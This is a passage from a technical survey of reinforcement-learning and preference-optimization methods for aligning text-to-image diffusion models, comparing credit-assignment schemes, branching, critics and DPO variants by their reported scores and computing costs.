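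In a longer run that used GenEval itself as the reward, the stepwise model reached 0.87 after 400 GPU-hours. The paper compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 when its own team trained it for longer. The result is evidence that the stepwise method learns faster, but not that it can reach a higher score.

The researchers also tried three more elaborate designs:

- subtracting a running average of each step's usual gain, to reduce noise;
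- crediting each step with a discounted share of the later gains, in case it had made them possible;
- replacing the random sampler with a deterministic rule that trains each prediction to match a later one.

None of these designs clearly improved on the plain gain, and the third made training much less stable. The second design's failure makes sense if the previews are reasonably accurate. An accurate expected reward already includes a step's likely later effects, so adding the later gains would mostly add noise from later random draws.

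### Turning points and long-term effects

*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, from February 2026, presents TP-GRPO, which also rewards the change in score at each step but gives some steps credit for everything that follows them.

To score a latent, the program runs all the remaining steps deterministically and scores the finished picture. It then looks for turning points, which are steps that move the score in the direction of the trajectory's overall trend just after the previous step moved it the other way. Suppose the finished pictures from successive latents score 0.60, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. The overall trend is upwards. The first step lowers the score by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.05, so the second is a turning point. Instead of 0.05, it receives the whole improvement from the start of that step to the end of the trajectory,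 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The last two steps keep their own gains of 0.15 and 0.10.

A step can also turn a rising trajectory into a falling one, and its long-term reward is then the whole decline. The first step has no predecessor, so it qualifies for a long-term reward if its own change matches the overall trend. A stricter version of the method accepts a later step only if the score keeps moving in the same direction afterwards, so the long-term reward is always larger than the step's own. The program also balances the number of positive and negative long-term rewards in each batch.

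The rewards in the example add up to 0.45, although the score rose by only 0.20, because TP-GRPO counts the last two gains twice. If those gains came from lucky later draws, the turning point gets undeserved credit. The deterministic picture's score can be wrong because it comes from a single picture, as in the example of the hand, although the paper justifies its scores by describing that picture as an average over the possible random endings. When the score is wrong, later gains may contain some information that it missed, which is the best argument for including them.

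The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, legible text and PickScore. Without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 updates to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300. Each update took longer, but TP-GRPO was still ahead after equal training time. It also beat Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the turning points from that of the plain gains, which had already proved useful in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

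A further test suggests that the last steps contribute little. Adding random noise at only eight steps, which limited training to those steps, improved the results and saved time. Adding it at only four steps made the results much worse.

### One split and four endings

Branching avoids the need to score unfinished images. A program runs the generator to a chosen step, makes several continuations from the latent at that step, and scores the finished images. Suppose four continuations score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average, 0.6, represents the latent's typical result, and the scores differ from it by 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of 0.21 gives advantages of 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94.

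These differences must come from draws made after the split, because everything before it was identical. GRPO would also assign all four advantages to the steps before the split, where they cancel because the four images share those steps. When each image has its own early steps, the advantages don't cancel within the group.

The average of 0.6 also estimates the expected reward at the shared latent. If the endings from another latent at the same step average 0.4, the steps that led to the first latent appear better than those that led to the second. But with only four endings from each latent, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of about 0.17 if scores vary as much as they do here, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. The program would need about 12 endings from each latent to reduce the typical error to half the gap.

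### B2-DiffuRL: comparing the best and worst endings

*Towards Better Alignment* calls its method B2-DiffuRL, which adds branching to the paper's approach of training the last steps first. At the first of the steps currently in training, the method splits each trajectory into three continuations. It trains on the best continuation if that one scores above the prompt's recent average, and on the worst if that one scores below the average. In the example of four endings, with a recent average of 0.6, it would train on the images that scored 0.9 and 0.4. The steps after the split share the credit, and the steps before it receive none.

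The team measured how often a split produced both well-matched and poorly matched images, using 256 splits at each point in a 20-step trajectory.

| Steps left after the split | Splits with both good and bad endings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 6 | 15.6% |
| 10 | 28.9% |
| 14 | 43.0% |
| 20 | 66.4% |

Early splits produce more contrast, but they also spread the credit from each comparison over more steps. With only two steps left, most splits give the program little to learn from.

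Late splits are also sensitive to errors in the reward. The team made 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last denoising step and looked identical. A reward like the one Black and colleagues used, which compares LLaVA's description with the prompt, often gave the two images scores more than 0.01 apart, while training raised this reward by only 0.01 to 0.03 in total. The team recommends CLIP scores for training because they almost never differed by more than 0.01.

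In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, B2-DiffuRL achieved higher CLIP scores than DDPO for the same number of reward queries, up to 25,600. On new prompts about animals and their activities, B2-DiffuRL raised the score from 0.352 to 0.375, while DDPO raised it to 0.370. A human evaluation provides better evidence than the reward scores. When 80 people picked the image that best matched the prompt, they chose B2-DiffuRL's images more often than DDPO's or the original model's.

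B2-DiffuRL also avoided a problem with DDPO, which turned nearly all the animals into cartoons. Images that split late usually share a style, so comparing them can't reward that style. The team's diversity score for the animal prompts was 1.318 for the original model, 1.313 for B2-DiffuRL and 1.289 for DDPO.

### TempFlow-GRPO: one random step at a time

TempFlow-GRPO isolates a single step by running the generator deterministically up to that step, making one random draw there, and continuing deterministically to the end. If the four endings in the example came from four such draws, each draw would be wholly responsible for its image's score. The method repeats this at every step of the trajectory, using four starting noises with six continuations each. Its final version compares only images that started from the same noise.

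*TempFlow-GRPO* also measured how much a single draw affects the result, using 24 images for each of 200 prompts. PickScore varied most when the draw came in the first few of ten steps and hardly varied when it came near the end.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation hides this difference, and the structure of Flow-GRPO's sampler then gives late steps more weight than early ones. For steps of equal size, the update is proportional to

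$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

which is 0.33 at $s = 0.9$ and 3 at $s = 0.1$, so the late step counts nine times as much. TempFlow-GRPO's weighting by noise level makes this factor equal for all steps.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method reached 0.95 on GenEval after about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took about 5,600. Much of this improvement doesn't depend on extra scores. After 1,200 updates, Flow-GRPO scored 0.92 with weighting by noise level, compared with 0.82 without it. Branching added about five percentage points, and comparing only images with the same starting noise added about two.

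The TP-GRPO paper later tested TempFlow-GRPO's branching without the noise weights. The table shows its results, with the score each model was trained on and an automatic measure of image quality. The TP-GRPO results are for its stricter version.

| | GenEval | Quality | Text accuracy | Quality | PickScore | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.603 | 3.83 | 0.455 | 3.83 | 21.44 | 3.83 |
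| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 3.86 | 0.958 | 3.46 | 24.02 | 3.97 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.970 | 3.40 | 0.969 | 2.76 | 24.45 | 3.86 |
| TP-GRPO | 0.973 | 3.98 | 0.965 | 3.48 | 24.67 | 3.99 |

Both methods improved the training scores slightly, most clearly on PickScore. Branching alone lowered image quality on all three tasks compared with Flow-GRPO. A competing team ran this test without part of TempFlow-GRPO, so the results are weak evidence about the full method. All three methods score close to the maximum on GenEval and the text task, so better credit assignment could raise those scores only slightly.

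### BranchGRPO: averaging scores back up a tree

*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from one noise sample and repeatedly splits every branch of the trajectory in two. Splits at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a 20-step trajectory produce 16 images. The method scores these images, gives each earlier latent the average score of the images that descend from it, and then compares latents at the same depth.

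In a smaller tree, two latents at the same depth each lead to four finished images. If the scores average 0.6 for the first latent's images and 0.4 for the second's, the average at that depth is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The steps leading to the two latents then get advantages of +1 and −1. Each finished image's score therefore helps evaluate several earlier steps, with no further scoring.

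The measurement is coarse, however. The number of final images descended from a latent falls from eight just after the first split to one after the last. Every step after the last split gets that one image's score, so half of the trajectory still has uniform credit. Each step is also compared with all the others at its depth across the whole tree, so a poor late step can get a positive advantage because its branch started well.

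Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the endings the generator was more likely to produce. This raised the score on HPS v2.1, the reward used in training, only from 0.361 to 0.363. Splitting early worked better than splitting late, which fits the measurements from B2-DiffuRL and TempFlow-GRPO.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev and compared the results with DanceGRPO. The original model scored 0.313 on HPS v2.1, DanceGRPO 0.360 and the basic version of BranchGRPO 0.363. The best version, which skips the updates for a moving range of steps, reached 0.369. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 16 percent over DanceGRPO, but the best version scored only 2.5 percent higher than DanceGRPO. The basic version scored 16 percent higher than the original model.

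The time saving is more convincing. Because the branches share their early steps, an update took 493 seconds instead of 698, and 314 seconds in the best version. With 81 images per prompt, an update took over 3,500 seconds with DanceGRPO and 680 with BranchGRPO. Larger trees also gave higher rewards, so the main benefit may be that developers have time to compare more images.

### Reward models for noisy images

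A network that could judge the noisy latent directly would make both previews and branches unnecessary. *TempFlow-GRPO* mentions an earlier method, step-aware preference optimization, that trains a preference model on both noisy and clean images. The paper describes such models as very hard to train because it is often unclear what a noisy image will become.

Human comparisons of finished images don't always apply to noisy versions of those images. A developer could add noise to both images in a labelled pair and keep the label, but if people chose the winner for its well-drawn hands, the label is meaningless at a noise level where no hands are visible. A model can then do no better than predict a probability close to one half for each image.

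A latent reward model builds on the image generator instead of on a network such as CLIP. The generator was pretrained on noisy latents and already takes the noise level as an input. The reward model can therefore score latents directly, without decoding each one into pixels. It still can't recover details that the generator has not yet formed.

### Learning to predict the final reward

Unlike a reward model, a critic predicts the average score that the current generator would get by continuing from a given latent. Previews and branches are used to estimate this same expected reward. The change in the critic's prediction across a step shows how much that step helped. DPOK's learned baseline is an early example of a critic.

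Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, made a critic from a copy of the generator. They added small attention layers that gather information from the network and a final layer that outputs one number, $V_\phi(z_t, t, y)$, for the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $y$. The generator makes an image, an automatic reward scores it, and every latent on the trajectory gets that score as its target $\hat R$. Training then reduces

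$$\big(V_\phi(z_t, t, y) - \hat R\big)^2$$

A single trajectory gives the same target at every step, so finding which step mattered requires comparing many trajectories. If half of the trajectories that pass through similar latents end with a score of 1 and half with 0, the best prediction at those latents is 0.5. If trajectories that pass through a set of similar latents one step later nearly always end with 1, the prediction there is close to 1, and the step between them gets the credit for the increase.

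Liang and colleagues give several reasons why earlier critics were unstable. Many critics judged pictures reconstructed from noisy latents, and these pictures are blurred and unfamiliar to networks trained on clean images. A critic built from a generator also starts with predictions on the wrong scale, because the original network outputs a whole latent instead of a single score. These predictions can send the generator in a bad direction before the critic has learned anything. The team therefore trains only the critic for a short time before updating the generator. They also feed the step number directly into the critic's final layer so that it can adjust its predictions to the noise level.

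The table compares the critic with GRPO after 300 rounds of training. Both methods scored the same number of images, and each column shows a separate run trained on that column's reward.

| | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.252 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, critic | 0.391 | 0.639 | 0.265 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0.360 | 0.962 | 0.565 |
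| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, critic | 0.364 | 0.976 | 0.588 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The team also tested critics that score reconstructed pictures, built on CLIP, BLIP and HPS v2.1. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, training with these critics reached 0.332 to 0.361, less than the 0.378 that GRPO reached without a critic. A poor estimate of each step's contribution can therefore be worse than giving every step equal credit. The latent critic was also faster, computing its values in 10 seconds, while the others took 28 to 35.

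Higher scores did not always mean better pictures. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator often left out the background. Adding HPS v2.1 as a second reward, with its own output layer in the critic, delayed the problem but did not prevent it. Better credit assignment can't correct a reward that omits part of what people want, and it may help the generator exploit the omission sooner.

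### The cost in computing and scores

The table compares the cost of the methods. The number of scores is the number needed for each image that GRPO would score once.

| Method | Scores | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | About 10 | Generation takes 1.8 to 3.8 times as long |
| TP-GRPO | About 10 | Up to 55 extra network passes for a 10-step image |
| B2-DiffuRL | 1, but at least one image in three goes unused | 36 hours, against 60 for DDPO |
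| TempFlow-GRPO | About 10 | Sampling costs about 4.5 times as much |
| BranchGRPO | 1 | 493 seconds per update, against 698 for DanceGRPO |
| Latent critic | 1 | A second large network to run and train |

With a small reward model, the extra scores add little time. Scoring with PickScore took 2.8 seconds per update in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and 1.4 in Flow-GRPO. With UnifiedReward, which has 7 billion parameters, scoring took 115 seconds instead of 49, even with eight extra GPUs. B2-DiffuRL saves time because it updates only part of each trajectory during most of training.

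### When a person gives the scores

The number of scores matters much more if people provide them. A method that needs ten scores per image would increase the 32,000 human judgements in the earlier example to 320,000. At five cents and five seconds each, they would cost $16,000 and take 444 hours.

Many of those judgements would also be hard to make. A person might be able to count the objects in a blurred preview but not judge how beautiful a face will be. People could rate TP-GRPO's previews, which are complete pictures, but a gain is the difference between two ratings and contains the errors of both. If each rating is typically off by half a point on a five-point scale, the difference is typically off by about 0.7 points, which is far more than most late steps would change the picture's rating.

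Branching gives people finished images to judge, but they have to judge every image, and those from a late split may look the same. In B2-DiffuRL's measurements, more than nine in ten splits with two steps left produced either all good or all bad images. If a person marked each image as good or bad, nearly all the work of judging images from these splits would be wasted. Early splits produce clearer differences, and a person could compare the finished images side by side.

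BranchGRPO's tree is better suited to human judges, because 16 judgements are enough to score both the finished images and the steps that led to them. Averaging also turns simple marks into finer scores. If people like six of the eight images that descend from one latent and two of the eight from another, the latents score 0.75 and 0.25. One wrong mark changes such an average by only 0.125, but it has its full effect on the steps after the last split, where each latent has one descendant.

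A critic learns from the scores of finished images, so it needs no additional judgements. It also combines evidence from many images, which should average out some of the random errors in people's scores. But it needs enough scored images to make useful predictions before it can be used to train the generator. Liang and colleagues trained theirs only on automatic rewards. With a few hundred human scores, the critic might learn little more than which prompts are easy. Its predictions also go out of date as the generator changes, so a person would have to keep scoring new images throughout training.

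## Learning directly from pairs of finished images

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on people's comparisons without first turning them into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed it for language models with up to 6 billion parameters in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, it worked at least as well as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. DPO needs some changes to work with image generators, because it requires the likelihood of a finished output.

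### The DPO loss

The derivation starts from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, in which an image's probability is proportional to its original probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Here $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible image. But it is the same for two images from one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, training then reduces

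$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the image more likely than it was under the original model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to an added amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount changes neither the preferences nor the best generator.

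Suppose training has doubled the preferred image's probability and halved the rejected one's. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted probability of the person's choice is 80 percent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes give only 67 percent, so the generator has to move further from the original model to fit the label equally well.

The gradient raises the likelihood of the preferred image and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size depends on the probability the model gives to ranking the pair the wrong way round. This probability is 0.5 before training and 0.2 after the changes in the example with $\beta = 1$. Language models trained without this weighting sometimes degenerated. But a mislabelled pair can keep a large weight. Adaptive-DPO and the smoothed labels of Lu and colleagues reduce the influence of doubtful pairs.

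### D3PO: applying the label to every step

A diffusion model cannot readily compute the likelihood of a finished image. It can compute the probability of a whole trajectory, but Yang and colleagues estimated that training on this directly would take over 100 GB of GPU memory. Their method, D3PO, generates two images from the same starting noise, asks a person which is better, and applies the DPO loss to one pair of matching steps at a time:

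$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}\right)$$

This approach assumes that if a person prefers one image, every step in generating it was better than the corresponding step in generating the other. Yang and colleagues took the idea from game-playing programs, which are trained by rewarding every move in a won game and penalizing every move in a lost one.

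This assumption can easily be false. Suppose both images start with an expected reward of 0.5. In image B, an early step creates an excellent composition and raises the expected reward to 0.8, but a late step ruins the face and lowers it to 0.3. In image A, the early step creates a dull composition and lowers the expected reward to 0.4, but good late steps raise it to 0.7. A person prefers A, so D3PO makes A's dull composition more likely and B's excellent one less likely. Such mistakes should cancel out over many comparisons, as they do with a shared reward in policy gradients, but this requires people to judge more images.

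D3PO's derivation also has a gap. In ordinary DPO, $Z(c)$ cancels because both images have the same prompt. In D3PO, the corresponding constant also depends on the current latent, so it cancels at the first step, where both trajectories have the same noise, but not afterwards, when the latents differ. The paper's formula leaves the constant out. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*. They argue that existing DPO methods give biased reward estimates for intermediate images and so can rank them in the wrong order.

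### The human experiments with D3PO

Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO with software instead of people choosing between the images. Depending on the test, the software chose the image with the smaller file, the larger file or the higher aesthetic score. D3PO did nearly as well as methods that used the scores themselves, including DDPO, although it was trained only on which image in each pair scored higher.

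In the other experiments, people supplied the training signal. For the prompt "1 hand", Stable Diffusion 1.5 made seven images from each starting noise, and people marked the deformed ones. The program treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one, so a group of seven with three marked images gives 12 pairs. After five rounds of 1,000 images, the share of normal hands had risen substantially. At the rates assumed earlier, 5,000 judgements would cost $250 and take about seven hours. Some hands in the sample images still had faults, and most were open with the fingers spread, so the improvement may partly have come from the generator producing an easy pose more often. In a similar experiment with a generator of anime characters, the rate of deformed bodies fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

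The safety experiment used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art", that could produce either ordinary or explicit images. One person labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, and another checked the labels. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model consistently produced safe images. With so few prompts, the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to other requests.

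The largest experiment concerned how well images matched their prompts. In each of ten rounds, the generator made two images for each of 4,000 prompts, and 16 evaluators chose between them. Five other people then compared the trained model with three alternatives on 300 prompts.

| Version | ImageReward score | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Trained to imitate the preferred images | 0.08 | 11.0% |
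| Reward weighting | 0.17 | 18.7% |
| D3PO | 0.27 | 55.7% |

This is better evidence than most in the field, because people both supplied the training signal and judged the results. It took 40,000 comparisons, which would cost $2,000 and take 56 hours, or three and a half per evaluator. Hiranaka and colleagues later designed HERO to need far fewer judgements and compared it with D3PO.

### Diffusion-DPO: adding noise to finished images

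D3PO needs the trajectory that produced each image, but datasets such as Pick-a-Pic contain only finished images. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, does not need the trajectories. The program picks a random noise level $t$ and adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ to each image in a pair. Both the generator in training and a frozen copy of the original then try to predict that noise. For each image, the program calculates how much the generator's squared error differs from the original's:

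$$d = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

A negative $d$ means that the generator now predicts the noise better than the original did, which suggests that it has become more likely to make that image. Training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(-k\,(d_w - d_l)\big)$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and an optional weight for the noise level.

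Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, explain the approximations behind this loss. The exact version would average over all the trajectories by which the current generator could have reached each image. That is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO uses randomly noised copies of the image. The two are equivalent only if the generator exactly reverses the noising process, which becomes less certain as training changes the generator. Diffusion-DPO also applies the loss to one noise level at a time instead of the whole trajectory, which gives an upper bound on the intended loss. Like D3PO, it uses the person's verdict at every noise level, even where the noise hides what the person based the choice on.

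Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, and human evaluators preferred the trained model to the original. SDXL dates from 2023, and later comparisons of this method on images rely mostly on reward models.

In some of those comparisons, training only on the preferred images works better. The 2025 version of Kang and colleagues' paper compared several trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original on five automatic measures. On average, the copy trained with Diffusion-DPO won 69 percent of comparisons, and a copy trained only to imitate the preferred images won 77 percent. On SDXL the order was reversed. *ToPO* (2026) gives a PickScore of 22.26 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.48 for imitation.

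*Diffusion-RPO* (2024) offers a likely explanation. Pick-a-Pic's images came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's images but worse than the finished SDXL's, so imitating them improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 and harms SDXL. DPO can still learn from a pair of mediocre images because it uses the difference between them.

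Because the loss depends only on the difference $d_w - d_l$, it can fall even when the generator gets worse at modelling both images. Suppose the original model's squared error is 0.50 for both images. If training reduces the error to 0.46 for the preferred image and raises it to 0.54 for the rejected one, $d_w - d_l$ is −0.08. If the errors instead rise to 0.55 and 0.63, the difference and the loss are the same. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, identify this as a fault of the standard loss and point out that a wider gap does not necessarily produce better pictures.

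### SIPO: removing unreliable steps

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found this fault when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. The implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected images fell during training. To find out which steps were responsible, the team calculated an importance weight at each noise level:

$$w_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{exact}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, x_0)}$$

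The weight is the probability of a step under the generator divided by its probability under exact denoising towards the known finished image. A low weight means the generator would be unlikely to take the step it is being trained on.

Weights below 0.9 occurred at noise levels 0 to 63 out of 1,000. The paper calls these "early timesteps", but in its notation 0 is the clean image, so they are the last steps of a trajectory. They correspond to only the last two or three steps of an evenly spaced 40-step sampler. Very little randomness remains there, which probably explains the low weights, since even a small prediction error makes the correct step seem improbable.

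SIPO's result therefore agrees with measurements by Zhu and colleagues and in *TempFlow-GRPO* showing that early steps carry most of the reward signal. SIPO recommends concentrating on "middle-to-late timesteps", but timesteps are numbered in reverse, so these are the early and middle steps of the trajectory.

The method first removes or reduces the influence of steps with low importance weights. It then multiplies the difference in implicit rewards by the larger of the two images' inverse weights, clipped to a narrow range around 1. If the weights are 0.95 for the preferred image and 1.02 for the rejected one, the inverses are about 1.05 and 0.98, so the difference grows by about 5 percent. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 worked best in the team's tests. That range limits the change to 10 percent, so most of the benefit should come from filtering the steps.

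The results support this. Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore was 20.73 originally, 20.97 with Diffusion-DPO, 21.57 with the filtering alone and 21.68 with the full method. ImageReward scores were nearly the same, at 0.299 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.305 with SIPO. SIPO's clearer advantage is stability. Diffusion-DPO's images deteriorated after about 4,000 training steps, sometimes with halos around objects, while SIPO's did not. People judged only the team's video generators, and ranked SIPO's video first 67 percent of the time on 200 prompts.

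### Giving early steps more training

Kang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) use "early" in its usual sense of near pure noise. They checked how often the implicit reward was higher for the image a person had preferred, and found it least accurate in the early steps. This is consistent with the evidence that early steps matter most. A draw near pure noise can decide the composition, but two finished images with that much noise added look almost alike, so the label is hard to learn from.

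Their method trains more often on early steps and gives them more weight in the loss. It also regularly replaces the frozen reference with the current generator, which lets the generator move further from the original model. It stops replacing the reference once the reference has drifted too far from the original, to keep the prediction errors from growing out of control. The table shows the effect of each part on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

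| | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| With more training on early steps | 21.10 | 0.16 |
| With an updated reference | 21.88 | 0.58 |
| With both | 21.93 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from updating the reference, and emphasizing early steps makes results worse when used alone. Kang and colleagues suggest that the generator must be free to change before it can learn preferences at those steps. The full method beat simple imitation of the preferred images in only 56 percent of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five automatic measures.

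The 2025 version of the paper also tested whether trained generators work as reward models, as they should in theory. On 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the released Diffusion-DPO model gave the preferred image a higher implicit reward only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The paper's own method reached 60 percent. Diffusion-DPO can evidently improve a generator's scores without making its implicit reward a useful predictor of which of two existing images people prefer.

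### PRDP: matching the difference in scores

When scores are available, PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction) can also use how much better one image is than the other. Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *PRDP*, start from the same ideal result as DPO. For two trajectories $a$ and $b$ from one prompt, it implies

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}$$

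Training reduces the squared gap between the two sides. If the images score 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 4. When the left-hand side is 3, the loss is 1, and once the left-hand side reaches 4, the pair has no further effect. DPO would keep increasing the left-hand side, though more and more weakly. PRDP also clips the change at each step, because without clipping the generated images soon turned into noise.

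The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with PRDP and with DDPO, using HPS v2 as the reward model. With 45 prompts, PRDP raised the score from 0.286 to 0.347, and DDPO raised it to 0.340. With more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised the score from 0.269 to 0.318, while DDPO became unstable and lowered it to 0.246. The comparison did not include GRPO. PRDP's large run needed 512,000 scores, which would cost $25,600 if people supplied them.

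### The limits of a fixed set of pairs

Diffusion-DPO saves labelling and computation because it reuses old judgements and doesn't generate or score any images during training. It avoids the high variance of policy gradients, but the SIPO experiments show that it is stable only with a suitable $\beta$ and a limited number of training steps.

A more basic limitation is that the pairs are fixed. Pick-a-Pic's labels cover only mistakes made by the models that generated its images. If a newer generator starts to turn illustrations into photographs, as Ban and colleagues' version of FLUX.2 did, the dataset may have no pair containing that mistake, in which case the loss cannot correct it directly.

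Training on images from stronger models does not necessarily help. The SIPO team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 700,000 human-labelled images from generators such as FLUX and DALL·E 3, most of which that model could hardly have produced itself. Training with Diffusion-DPO made it worse. Adding importance weighting prevented the decline but brought no clear improvement.

Deng and colleagues tested the value of fresh images by training PRDP once on 51,200 images from the original model and once on the same number collected from the model as it trained, over 100 rounds. The second version matched the first after about ten rounds, or roughly 5,000 scores, and kept improving. Reward models supplied the scores, but the advantage should also hold with human judgements, because new images show the generator's current mistakes.

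D3PO gets this benefit by asking people for new comparisons in every round, which takes more of their time. A reward model can label the new pairs instead, but the generator may learn to exploit it. In the SIPO paper's test on a video generator, Diffusion-DPO's results got steadily worse over ten rounds with a fixed reward model, a decline the paper attributes partly to reward hacking.

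## Learning from the finished image without dividing credit

Like Diffusion-DPO, several newer methods add fresh noise to finished images, but they learn from scores instead of labelled pairs and use images the generator makes during training. They discard the trajectory that produced each image and train on the finished image with almost the same loss as in pretraining. With automatic rewards, they learn several times faster than Flow-GRPO, although they don't divide credit among the steps.

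### DiffusionNFT: training towards and away from an image

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts per round and score them automatically. The program converts each score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \bar R}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the prompt's average score and $Z$ sets the scale. If $Z$ is 0.1, an image that scores 0.06 above average gets 0.8, and an average image gets 0.5.

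The program then adds fresh noise to the image, as in pretraining, which makes the true velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Training reduces

$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2$$

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the older copy of the generator that made the images. With $b = 1$, $v^+$ is simply the current prediction, and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Fitting the mirror image to a bad picture moves the real prediction away from that picture.

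Suppose the old copy predicts −2 in the earlier example, where the number's true velocity is −3. For an image with $r = 1$, the loss is lowest at a prediction of −3. For $r = 0$ it is lowest at −1, for $r = 0.8$ at −2.6, and for $r = 0.5$ at −2, so the prediction doesn't change. In general, the loss for a single image is lowest at $v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}})/b$.

Many images could produce the same noisy latent, so the network learns an average of their corrections. This averaging provides some credit assignment. If all those images have the same score, their corrections cancel, because the old prediction is already the average of their velocities. If some score higher than others, the average correction points towards the better ones. The cancellation is incomplete in a single batch, so the shared score still adds noise, as it does in policy gradients.

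The older copy's weights are a running average of the generator's. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the copy after every round instead, training started fast and then collapsed. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that learn an average velocity.

### AWM: the pretraining loss with positive and negative weights

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, use a simpler loss. AWM computes each image's advantage $A$ from its group, as GRPO does, and adds fresh noise to the image. It then reduces

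$$A\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_s, s, c) \rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss is the pretraining loss multiplied by the advantage. It pulls the prediction towards images with a positive advantage and pushes it away from the others. The second term is a KL penalty. This form of the loss applies when each batch is used for a single update, as in the team's main experiments. The team draws fresh noise six times per image.

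Xue and colleagues also offer an explanation for why policy gradients learn slowly. DDPO makes a particular step more or less likely, from a latent at noise level $s$ to the slightly cleaner one that the sampler drew, at level $u$. Leaving aside errors from the finite step size, they prove that this amounts to the pretraining loss with a noisier target. The network aims at the next latent, which still contains noise, instead of at the finished image. Both targets have the same average, but the noisier one has extra variance for every number in the latent:

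$$\kappa = \frac{(1-s)^2 u^2}{s^2\left[s^2(1-u)^2 - u^2(1-s)^2\right]}$$

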